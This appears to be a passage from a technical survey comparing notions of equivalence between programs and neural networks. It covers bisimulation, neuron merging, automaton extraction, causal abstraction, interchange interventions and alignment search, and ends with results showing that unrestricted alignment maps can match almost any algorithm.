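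The two tests can disagree when a program makes a hidden random choice. Suppose two programs each output "ready" and then a number, 1 or 2, chosen by a coin flip. The first program flips the coin after outputting "ready", while the second flips it beforehand and stores the result. Both produce "ready, 1" half the time and "ready, 2" half the time, so they are trace equivalent. But after "ready", the first program is in a state that leads to 1 with probability 0.5, whereas the second is in a state that is either certain to lead to 1 or certain not to. No state of the second program matches that state of the first, so the programs are not bisimilar.

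An observer who can copy states can detect this. If the observer saves each program just after "ready" and restarts it many times with fresh random numbers, the first program gives both answers and the second gives the same answer every time. A language model whose tokens are all visible behaves like the first program, because the visible text fixes the probabilities for everything that follows. A model that writes hidden reasoning before it answers can behave like the second, because it may already have chosen a number in that reasoning.

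### Hidden steps

The hidden coin flip is a step with no visible label. Computer scientists call such a step silent and write it as τ. If the test treats τ as an ordinary label, two systems can fail merely because one has more silent steps than the other. This would happen with two networks of different depths and no visible activations.

Weak bisimulation avoids this. When one system takes a visible step, the other may answer with the same visible step and any number of silent steps before and after it. When one system takes a silent step, the other may answer with any number of silent steps, including none. This sometimes equates too much, as an example from *Branching Time and Abstraction* shows:

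- The first system, a(τb + c), does a and reaches a state X. From X it can do c, or it can move silently to a state Y that offers only b.
- The second system, a(τb + c) + ab, can do the same, but it can also go straight from a to a state that offers only b.

If the second system takes its extra branch, the first can answer with a and then the silent step to Y. Both now offer only b, so the systems are weakly bisimilar. Branching bisimulation rejects the pair because the first system passes through X, where c is still possible, on its way to Y, and the extra branch has no such state. *Branching Bisimilarity with Explicit Divergence*, by van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka, defines the relation so that the answering system may take silent steps before it answers, but the state from which it answers must still match the state from which the other system moved, and the two systems' new states must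 also match.

The distinction between weak and branching bisimulation rarely matters for networks. *Branching Time and Abstraction* notes that all the main variants agree if one of the two systems has no silent steps. This applies when researchers compare a deep network with a short algorithm whose every step is visible, and hide the layers that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The 1985 theorem on determinate processes also covers silent steps, so traces and bisimulation still agree when researchers hide layers of a deterministic forward pass.

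Branching bisimulation does not distinguish a system that can take silent steps forever from one that cannot. Van Glabbeek and colleagues study a stricter version that does. A forward pass can't run forever because it has a fixed number of layers, but a model that produces hidden reasoning tokens without a limit can.

### Merging neurons

So far the tests have compared whole systems. One can also look for a bisimulation within a single system and merge the states it pairs, which gives a smaller system with the same behaviour. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, does something similar with neurons. An NN-bisimulation sorts the neurons of each layer into groups, and any two neurons in the same group must have

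- the same activation function,
- the same bias,
- and, for each group in the previous layer, the same sum of incoming weights from that group.

The merged network has one neuron for each group, and the weight between two merged neurons is the sum from the third condition. If the inputs and outputs stay ungrouped, the merged network computes the same function as the original.

Suppose two hidden neurons both compute h = ReLU(x), and the output adds 2 times the first to 3 times the second. Merging them gives one neuron with an outgoing weight of 5. Neurons in the next layer can then merge even if their incoming weights differ. In an example from Prabhakar, one neuron receives weights 1 and 3 from a merged pair, and another receives 2 and 2. Both neurons in the pair compute the same value h, so the sums are h + 3h and 2h + 2h. Both equal 4h, so the two receiving neurons can merge into one with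 an incoming weight of 4.

The definition resembles probabilistic bisimulation with the direction reversed. Related neurons must receive the same total weight from each group, whereas related states in probabilistic bisimulation must send the same total probability into each class. Prabhakar's algorithm finds the coarsest grouping by starting with all the neurons of a layer in one group, splitting them by activation function and bias, and then repeatedly splitting any group whose members receive different total weights from the same group. This takes polynomial time, although deciding whether two deep ReLU networks are equivalent is coNP-complete. The algorithm can be fast because its conditions are sufficient for equal outputs but not necessary. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x) always outputs twice the value of one that computes ReLU(x), but the algorithm puts them in different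 groups because their incoming weights differ.

The merged network is much closer to the original than a network that matches only its outputs, because on every input each merged neuron has the same value as every neuron it replaces. But it no longer has separate copies of those neurons, so it can respond differently when a neuron is switched off. In the example at x = 1, switching off the first of the two hidden neurons lowers the output from 5 to 3, whereas switching off the merged neuron lowers it to 0.

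Prabhakar expects few exact merges in practice and therefore defines an approximate version in which biases and sums may differ by up to δ. This approximate relation is no longer an equivalence relation. In one example with δ = 0.2, two neurons have incoming sums of 0.8 and 1.0, and a third neuron is close enough to the second but too far from the first. The second neuron can merge with either of the others, but all three cannot merge together, so there is no single coarsest grouping.

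The approximately merged network may give different outputs, and Prabhakar bounds the difference. Let n be the number of neurons in the widest layer, w the largest weight, p the largest number of groups in a layer, V a bound on the activations and k the number of layers after the input. For activation functions such as ReLU and tanh, which never change faster than their input, set a = nw and b = (pV + 1)δ. Here b is the new error that merging can add at each layer, and a is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify the error it inherits. Prabhakar doubles this factor, because two neurons that each lie within some distance of the merged value may lie twice that distance from each other. Adding up the errors over k layers gives

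error ≤ b × ((2a)ᵏ − 1) / (2a − 1)

The theorem as printed has 2/a in place of 2a, but the recursion in its proof leads to the formula above.

The bound grows exponentially with depth. With 100 neurons per layer, weights up to 0.1, 50 groups, activations up to 1 and δ = 0.001, b is 0.051 and a is 10. After three layers the bound is about 21, far larger than any activation in the network. The actual error could be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, in which all the errors add up. Prabhakar left experiments on large networks to future work, so we know that the error has a bound but not how well the approximation works on networks of practical size.

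### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each symbol. Some researchers try to describe such a network with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, a transition for each symbol and an output for each state. If the only outputs are "accept" and "reject", the automaton's language is the set of strings it accepts. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) proves that two states of deterministic automata have the same language exactly when some bisimulation contains them both. This parallels Park's theorem, except that here the observer also sees whether a state accepts.

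Minimising an automaton means merging all its bisimilar states. Consider a machine that counts the 1s in a string modulo 4 but reports only whether the count is odd:

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | even | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | odd | 3 | 0 |

States 0 and 2 have the same output, as do states 1 and 3. An input of 0 leaves every state unchanged, and an input of 1 takes each pair to the other. The pairing is therefore a bisimulation, and merging each pair reduces the machine to a counter modulo 2. If the machine instead output whether the count is a multiple of 4, no two of its states would be bisimilar and all four would remain.

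A recurrent network trained on parity could work like the four-state machine. Its hidden states might form four clusters and move from one to the next each time the network reads a 1. Extracting an automaton from the network and minimising it would then give two states. The minimised automaton would accept the same strings as the network, but it would not show that the network counts to four. Minimisation would preserve the four states only if the cluster were part of the output.

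In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published a well-known method for extracting an automaton from a neural network. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin devised in 1987 that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which is settled by running the network and seeing whether it accepts the string. The second is whether a candidate automaton is correct. To check this, Weiss and colleagues divide the network's space of hidden states into regions, which gives a second, rougher automaton, and compare it with the candidate. If the two disagree on a string, they run the network on that string. If the network's result differs from the candidate's, the candidate was wrong and L* continues learning. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse and the method splits them.

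The hidden states therefore help find mistakes, but they don't determine how many states the final automaton has. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers it has received, so for the network that counts to four, it would reach the two-state machine without proposing the larger one. The extracted automaton is evidence about the network's behaviour on strings, including strings outside the test set, but only indirect evidence about its mechanism.

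In 2019, the same three researchers extended the approach to language models, where the extracted automaton gives a probability for each next token. They merged two states if these probabilities differed by no more than a set tolerance after the same continuations. Being within tolerance is not a transitive relation, as with Prabhakar's δ, so they had to add a clustering step. The automaton's states therefore depend partly on how the algorithm draws the clusters.

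## Equivalence under intervention: causal abstraction

With the middle value hidden, all four parity programs are equivalent under both trace equivalence and bisimulation, because neither test lets the observer change anything during a run. An intervention sets an internal value during a run, or replaces the rule that computes it, and then lets the computation continue. In a labelled transition system, we can add interventions as extra labelled transitions. Halfway through program A, the state consists of m and x3, and each such state gains two transitions, labelled "set the middle value to 0" and "set the middle value to 1".

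The extra steps separate states that used to match. Program A outputs 1 from both the state m = 0, x3 = 1 and the state m = 1, x3 = 0, so the earlier bisimulation grouped them together. After the step "set the middle value to 0", A outputs 1 from the first state and 0 from the second. The extra steps also separate whole programs. On the input 100, A and B both return 1, but if we set the middle value to 0 partway through, A returns 0 XOR 0 = 0 and B returns 1 XOR 0 = 1. The observer still sees only outputs, but now has more traces to compare. Each intervention leads to exactly one state, so the programs remain deterministic, and by Park's theorem the two tests still agree.

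The enlarged test separates programs A and C because the middle value can be set to 2 in C but not in A. Yet a 2 in C has the same effect on the output as a 0. Causal abstraction takes this into account. It is a relation between two causal models in which the simpler one can be used, through a fixed translation, to predict the effects of interventions on the more detailed one.

### Causal models

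A deterministic causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, also distinguish variables whose values come from outside the model, such as a program's inputs. As a causal model, program A has three inputs and two rules, one for m and one for the output. The intervention m ← 0 replaces the rule for m with the constant 0 and leaves the output's rule unchanged. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and the arithmetic of each layer as its rules. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change these variables with perfect precision, which is impossible for the weather or an economy.

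Beckers and Halpern attach a list of allowed interventions to each model, because some interventions on a detailed model have no counterpart in a simpler one. In one of their examples, a detailed model records the votes of 99 people, and a simpler one records only the totals for three groups of 33. Changing one person's vote does not clearly correspond to any intervention on the totals.

### The commuting condition

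Let L be the detailed model and H the simpler one. A translation τ turns each complete state of L into a complete state of H, and a second translation ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The models must satisfy the following equation for every input u and every allowed intervention i:

τ(state of L on input u after i) = state of H on input τ(u) after ω(i)

On the left we intervene and then translate, and on the right we translate and then intervene. The two operations commute if both orders always give the same result.

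To translate C into A, let τ replace n with n mod 2 and leave the inputs and output unchanged. Suppose we set n to 1 on the input 110. C returns (1 + 0) mod 2 = 1, and its state translates to m = 1 and output 1. If we translate first, we set m to 1 in A, which returns 1 XOR 0 = 1. The two results also match for every other input and value of n, because (n + x3) mod 2 equals (n mod 2) XOR x3. They match without an intervention too, because (x1 + x2) mod 2 equals x1 XOR x2.

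The equation alone is too weak a test. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a version, called exact transformation, that lets one choose τ and ω separately. Beckers and Halpern show the problem using two models, each with two binary variables, X1 and X2. In the first model, X2 copies X1. In the second, X1 and X2 get their values from separate outside sources. The only interventions allowed are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If τ leaves the variables' values unchanged and ω turns setting X1 to a value into setting both variables to that value, the equation holds in both directions, even though X1 causes X2 only in the first model.

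Their remedy is to derive ω from τ:

1. Take all the states of L that are compatible with an intervention. For n ← 2, these are the states of C in which n is 2.
2. Translate them with τ, which gives all the states of A in which m is 0.
3. If these are exactly the states compatible with some intervention on H, that intervention is the translation. Here it is m ← 0. Otherwise, the original intervention has no translation.

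Beckers and Halpern also require that τ map at least one state of L to each state of H. Their strictest relation is constructive abstraction, which they expect to be the most common in practice. It divides the variables of L into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of H and possibly one more to ignore, and τ determines the value of each variable of H from its group alone.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every translation of this kind can be built from three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Going from C to A only requires merging values, since 0 and 2 both become 0. Going from D to A requires all three operations, if we treat D's copied bits as separate variables c1, c2 and c3. We ignore c3, merge c1 and c2 into one variable, and then merge its values 00 and 11 into 0, and 01 and 10 into 1. Setting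 c1 to 1 and c2 to 0 makes D look up the row for 1, 0 and x3, which contains the same answer that A gives when m is 1.

### A one-way relation

A cannot be translated into C. When m is 0, C's n is 0 if the first two inputs were both 0, and 2 if they were both 1. No function of m can return both. The following table shows which of the programs A, B and C are constructive abstractions of which programs:

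| Detailed program | Abstracts to A? | Abstracts to B? | Abstracts to C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | yes, m = n mod 2 | no | yes |
| D | yes, m = c1 XOR c2 | yes, m′ = c2 XOR c3 | yes, n = c1 + c2 |

The table assumes that every input and output stands for itself. A translation that could swap x1 and x3 would turn B into A.

Every model is an abstraction of itself, and an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original model, as in the chain from D to C to A. The relation is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, so it is not an equivalence relation. It is closer to simulation, which also has a direction. Requiring constructive abstraction in both directions would make the relation symmetric, but two finite models would then need the same number of variables with the same numbers of values, and could differ only in the names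 of those variables and values. No two of the four programs would be equivalent under this relation.

Causal abstraction discards detail by design. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found none that required distinct variables of the detailed model to stay distinct. As a result, "this network implements that algorithm" is a weaker claim than "these two systems have the same mechanism". For example, D implements both A and B in this sense, but neither A nor B is an abstraction of the other.

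### Interchange interventions

A network's activations are real numbers, and most of the values one could give them never occur in an ordinary run. Researchers therefore usually take the new value from another run. In an interchange intervention, they run the system on a source input and record the internal value of interest. They then run it on a base input, overwrite the same value with the recorded one and let the run finish. With base 000 and source 100, the programs give these results:

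| Program | Value recorded from the source | Output on the base after patching |
|---|---|---|
| A | m = 1 | 1 |
| B | m′ = 0 | 0 |
| C | n = 1 | 1 |
| D | c1, c2 = 1, 0 | 1 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Suppose A is the algorithm and the other programs are networks. There are 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of base and source. C agrees with A on all 64, so its accuracy is 1. B agrees with A on only 32, so its accuracy is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Those 32 include all eight combinations in which the base and source are the same input, where the patch changes nothing and the comparison tests only ordinary behaviour.

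*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a perfect score for every variable as a sign that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. This is true only of effects on the output. If we swap the roles and treat C as the algorithm, A also scores 64 out of 64, although it cannot be translated into C. The score does not reflect this because a 0 and a 2 in C lead to the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues guard against this separately by translating each recorded activation into the value that the algorithm has on the same input. The abstraction fails if one activation would need two translations, as m = 0 does here.

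In a small enough system, researchers can test every combination of base and source inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand so that it would compare two pairs of shapes. With three possible shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. They checked all of these in code and confirmed that the commuting condition holds. For a trained network, the main difficulty is knowing which activations to patch.

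### Changing the coordinates

Constructive abstraction assigns each activation to at most one variable of the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how this can hide a match. The network takes two bits, p and q, and should return "true" only if both are 1. It computes

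h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and returns "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. The algorithm simply stores p and q separately and then combines them with AND.

Suppose we match h1 with the stored p and h2 with the stored q. We take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, and patch the stored p. The algorithm now has two 1s and returns "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network returns "false", and the match fails.

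But h1 and h2 are p and q in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the pair back, patch its first coordinate and rotate again, the network has the same activations as on the input 1, 1, and it returns "true". Every interchange done this way gives the right result.

The rotation is what Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a bijective translation, which gives each state of a model exactly one new description and loses no information. They prove that a model and its bijective translation always satisfy the commuting condition, so the rotation alone is no evidence about which algorithm the network implements. The substantive claim is that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network in its new coordinates. The rotation determines which quantities count as variables, and the constructive abstraction then discards detail.

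Patching one rotated coordinate changes both h1 and h2, and their new values still depend partly on their original ones, so it is not the same as setting a neuron to a constant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore extend the theory to interventions that edit an existing rule. This is like letting a calculation produce a number and then changing its tens digit to 7 while keeping the other digits. In their theory, a set of such edits counts as acting on separate variables if edits to different variables can be made in any order with the same result and a second edit to the same variable overrides the first.

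### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Start with some rotation matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations with R.
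4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back with R⁻¹ and let the network finish.
5. Make the corresponding interchange in the algorithm, and measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's.
6. Adjust R to reduce this difference, and repeat with other inputs.

If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, each can have its own source. The search leaves the network's weights fixed and changes only R, the alignment map, which specifies the directions of the network's internal state that represent each variable.

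Researchers still have to choose the number of coordinates in the first step by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number too. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the source's value goes into the patch, and trains the weights along with the rotation.

The same idea can compare two trained networks directly, without comparing either to an algorithm. *Model Alignment Search* presents a method that learns invertible linear maps between parts of two networks' activations, so that researchers can move a value from one network to the other. In counting tasks, for instance, they could transfer the item count between networks trained from different random initial weights.

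### A trained network that compares pairs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested their method on hierarchical equality, the task from the opening section in which the answer is yes if two pairs both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The input was four objects, w, x, y and z, each represented by a random list of numbers. They trained a three-layer feedforward network with ReLU activations, and it answered perfectly even for objects that were not in the training data.

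They then compared the network with three algorithms, all of which also solve the task perfectly. One first works out whether w = x and whether y = z, and then compares the two answers. Another works out only whether w = x as an intermediate step. The last merely stores w and leaves all the work to the final step. With 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated coordinates for each variable, the interchange intervention accuracies were as follows:

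| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether w = x | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The object w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing would score about 0.50, since there are only two possible answers. The first layer therefore matches the algorithm with two equality checks, and no layer matches the one that stores w. Using fewer coordinates lowered the first layer's score to 0.97 with two per variable and 0.88 with one. In a network with 32 neurons per layer, the best score for the two equality checks was 0.99.

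Alignments that used whole neurons did much worse. The one closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73, and the best one found by searching groups of neighbouring neurons scored 0.60. The 0.60 figure is less certain than the others because the paper prints the same nine results for this kind of search in both of its experiments.

All these accuracies are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation. A low score can also mean that the search missed a good rotation. For example, the rotation that scored 1.00 on both equality checks should do about as well on the first check alone, yet the separate search for that check reached only 0.90. As a further control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks. The search could not raise accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input.

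A network can get a perfect score whether it computes "w = x" or only keeps copies of w and x for a later layer to compare. Program D likewise matches A perfectly but holds only copies of the input bits. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked for copies by training a second rotation inside the coordinates for "w = x", to see whether some of them held w by itself. The accuracy was 0.51, so they concluded that the network had computed the relation.

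The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word. A set of coordinates in BERT's ninth layer seemed to represent whether one word implied the other, as "taxi" implies "car", and the match was perfect. But the second rotation split these coordinates into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. So the coordinates held a record of both words, much like D's copied bits, rather than the relation between them.

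### Bisimulation under intervention

Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, add interventions to the definition of bisimulation. Their systems consist of components, such as the login service, database and front end of a website. Each component has a current behaviour and a rule that computes its next behaviour from its current one and those of certain other components. At each step, one component updates. An intervention permanently replaces the rules of some components, for instance so that the database always reports that it is working. A new rule may depend only on components that the old rule could depend on.

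Two systems, each in a given state, are bisimilar under intervention if they meet the conditions of ordinary bisimulation and a further condition on interventions. Ordinary bisimulation requires that the same basic statements, such as "the front end shows an error", are true of both systems, and that each system can match every step of the other. The further condition is that for every intervention on either system, there is an intervention on the other after which the two changed systems are bisimilar under intervention.

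Chakraborty and colleagues prove that systems related in this way satisfy the same formulas of a logic that can express statements about interventions. The converse holds for systems with finitely many components and behaviours, if one leaves out the part of the logic that splits a system into subsystems.

They designed the relation for system and security models, and mention AI systems that learn only as a subject for future work. They connect it with Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of what caused a particular event, but not with causal abstraction. Still, the two ideas overlap for interventions that set values. We can pair each state of C with its translation in A. Whatever value we give n, we can give m the translated value and arrive at paired states, as the fourth condition requires. Every value of m is also the translation of some value of n, so the fifth condition also holds.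 If we relabel C's interventions so that "n ← 2" counts as "m ← 0", the two programs are bisimilar in the ordinary sense. The states match in both directions, while the values and labels are translated only from C to A.

The likeness has two limits. First, causal abstraction fixes the translation of interventions in advance, whereas the fourth and fifth conditions accept any intervention that works, even a different one in each state. Second, replacing a rule can reveal more than setting a value. For example, suppose we give C a new output rule that returns 0 when n is 0, x3 when n is 1, and 1 when n is 2. C now treats x3 in three ways, depending on the first two inputs. A's m has only two values, so no new rules for m and the output can make A treat x3 in more than two ways. So if choosing the input is the first step, as before, A and C are not bisimilar under intervention, even though A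 is a constructive abstraction of C.

### How the versions fit together

Lorenz and Tull (2026) report in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there are several definitions of causal abstraction and no agreement on which to use when. They unify the definitions using category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. They describe a model by the queries it can answer, such as "what is the output for a given input if we set this variable?" In these terms, all the definitions require that querying the detailed model and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and querying the simpler model. In category theory, a family of translations with this property is called a natural transformation.

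The definitions differ in what they count as a query and in which direction they translate queries. An upward abstraction starts from specific interventions on the detailed model. For the parity programs, it turns both "set n to 0" and "set n to 2" into "set m to 0". Exact transformations are upward abstractions. A downward abstraction starts from the simpler model and leaves the value open, so it turns "set m" into "set n". Most papers present constructive abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental and show that downward abstractions have upward counterparts. Abstractions based on interchange interventions, and those that spread a variable over many neurons, are further special cases.

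Their approach also leads to a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which applies the equation to each rule of the simpler model separately. C and A satisfy it. The rule for m agrees with the rule for n after translation, because x1 XOR x2 = (x1 + x2) mod 2, and the output rules agree for every value of n. Lorenz and Tull work out which groupings of variables make mechanism-level abstraction possible, but leave open how often it holds in typical applications.

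## How much freedom the matching of states may have

Program D implements both A and B, depending on how we group its copied bits. The pair c1 and c2 corresponds to A's m, and the pair c2 and c3 to B's m′. Under each grouping, patching the pair in D has the same effect on the output as patching the corresponding variable in A or B. With 100 as the base and 010 as the source, patching c1 and c2 makes D look up 010 and return 1, the same output A gives when m becomes 1. Patching c2 and c3 makes D look up 110 and return 0, the same output B gives when m′ becomes 1.

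These two claims concern different interventions, so both can be true. They conflict only if someone adds that D has just one algorithm.

### A spare copy of one bit

D may seem a special case, since it does nothing with its bits until the final lookup. But a small change lets even A pass as B. Suppose A keeps a copy of x2 that it never uses. Halfway through, its state is (m, x2, x3), and its output is still m XOR x3. Now relabel the state as follows:

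p = m XOR x2

q = x2 XOR x3

r = x3

The relabelling is a bijection, because we can recover the old values: x3 = r, x2 = q XOR r and m = p XOR q XOR r. On an ordinary run, p equals x1, since the two copies of x2 cancel, and q equals B's m′. The output m XOR x3 equals p XOR q, so in the new coordinates the program combines x1 with m′, as B does, and does not use r.

Patching q confirms the match:

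| State | m, x2, x3 | p, q, r |
|---|---|---|
| Base 100 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source 010 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base with q from the source | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

From the patched state, the program returns 0 XOR 0 = 0. B keeps x1 = 1, takes m′ = 1 from the source and also returns 0. The program and B agree on all 64 combinations of base and source, because the patched output is always the base's x1 XOR the source's m′. The patched state, (0, 1, 0), is also a normal one for the program, which reaches it without a patch on the input 110.

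Of the three values, only m and x3 affect the output, and the patch works by changing m. The spare copy supplies the information about when m should change, and no relabelling could succeed without it. The inputs 000 and 110 both leave the original A with m = 0 and x3 = 0, but B's m′ is 0 for one input and 1 for the other. The original A has discarded the information that distinguishes these inputs, and a bijection cannot restore it.

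Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar circuit for hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether two pairs are either both matching or both non-matching. One intermediate value records whether the first pair match. The other is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs and then copies to the output. Neither value records whether the second pair match, but we can work this out by checking whether the final answer agrees with the first comparison. After that relabelling, the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that makes two separate comparisons. The corresponding interventions are awkward, however, because to set the algorithm's first comparison to "equal", we have to fix one value in the circuit and also replace the rule for the other.

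Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementation relative to a class of allowed translations. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation from that class. A with a spare bit implements B if and only if the class includes the relabelling above. Their definition does not specify which class to use.

### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's answer

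Philosophers of mind discussed this problem long before anyone trained an alignment map. In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that their steps correspond. Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) later argued that such a loose requirement makes implementation trivial. For example, suppose a machine alternates between "on" and "off". A slowly cooling rock is in a different physical state each minute. If we label its states in odd minutes "on" and those in even minutes "off", the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine.

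David Chalmers answered in 1996 with a stricter condition. He described a computation's states as having several components. He required each component to correspond to a part of the physical system, and the causal relations among those parts to mirror the computation's rules. The rock fails because nothing about its temperature makes "on" lead to "off" as the machine's rules do.

Chalmers's answer also excludes the relabelling of A if the parts must be m, x2 and x3 themselves, because no grouping of those three values behaves like m′. It does not exclude it if any coordinate we can define counts as a part. Even on the strict reading, D implements both A and B.

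### Unrestricted maps match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much an unrestricted choice of coordinates allows. They let the alignment map be any bijection on each layer's activations, and considered interventions whose values come from runs on other inputs, including runs that already contain such interventions. Their theorem assumes that:

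- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, as with texts or digital images;
- different inputs always lead to different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations gives that output a strictly higher score than any other;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each variable of the algorithm and leave at least one spare in each layer;
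- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly. No interchange intervention can tell them apart.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Only countably many activation vectors can arise in a layer, but there are uncountably many real numbers. One can therefore choose new coordinates so that each coordinate, taken alone, has a different value for every vector. Each coordinate then works like a serial number that identifies the whole state.
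2. Any variable of the algorithm is a function of the input and earlier interventions, so one can read its value from the serial number in its assigned coordinate. The spare coordinate keeps a record of the rest.
3. A patch combines a serial number from the source with serial numbers from the base. Combinations that never arise without a patch in this layer are new points, and the map is free to translate them into any unused activations.
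4. For each new combination, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose activations from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees that some exist. Because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many nearby, so the supply never runs out.

The map thus contains the algorithm's output for every possible patch, much as D's table contains the output for every input. In the fourth step, the network contributes little more than its ability to produce each output from some activations. The second assumption serves the same purpose as the spare copy of x2, since a serial number can identify the input only if the state still determines that input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy this assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. Other networks may not, because a ReLU layer, for example,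 can permanently lose information.

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find by training, so they also ran experiments. They repeated Geiger, Wu and colleagues' study of hierarchical equality and added a non-linear alignment map, which was an invertible neural network. With linear maps, the match with the two equality checks again became much worse in the third layer. With the non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. Accuracy for the algorithm that stores only the first object stayed near 50% with every map, which the researchers attribute to their map's limited capacity. On untrained networks, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy for the two equality checks.

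Their other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or swapped. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for randomly initialised models. Randomly initialised models cannot pick the right name on their own, so they don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Their ability to pick it under intervention must have come largely from the map.

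Results with linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's own progress much more closely, approaching a perfect match only after full training. This is one reason to restrict the class of maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard give another, which is that later parts of a system can easily read linearly decodable information. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and some do not. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare the problem to an older debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from activations. Researchers never agreed on how complex a probe may be before it learns the task itself.

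We can also require a map to work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map they had learned for the language model failed. This test detects a map that has memorised particular names. The choice of new inputs matters, because the high scores reported above also came from held-out examples, but those examples did not have wholly new names.

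### Counting the explanations of a small network

The theorem relies on a map with almost no restrictions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found many rival explanations using much simpler maps, which assign 0 and 1 to ranges of activations. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, and searched it in two ways.

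In the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues ran every subgraph of the network as a network of its own and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. One neuron often allows several readings. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0.1 on the input 00, 0.4 on 01 and 10, and 0.9 on 11, it computes OR when activations above 0.2 count as 1, and AND when the threshold is 0.6. They required each neuron's reading to be consistent with the readings of the neurons that feed into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, 45,543 in all.

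The algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate gates. It tested two of the 56 such formulas within the allowed depth on this network. Both matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Together, the two formulas had 159 perfect mappings, not counting any that only narrowed the ranges of activations in another mapping.

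Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks of other sizes and with other logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the searches found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

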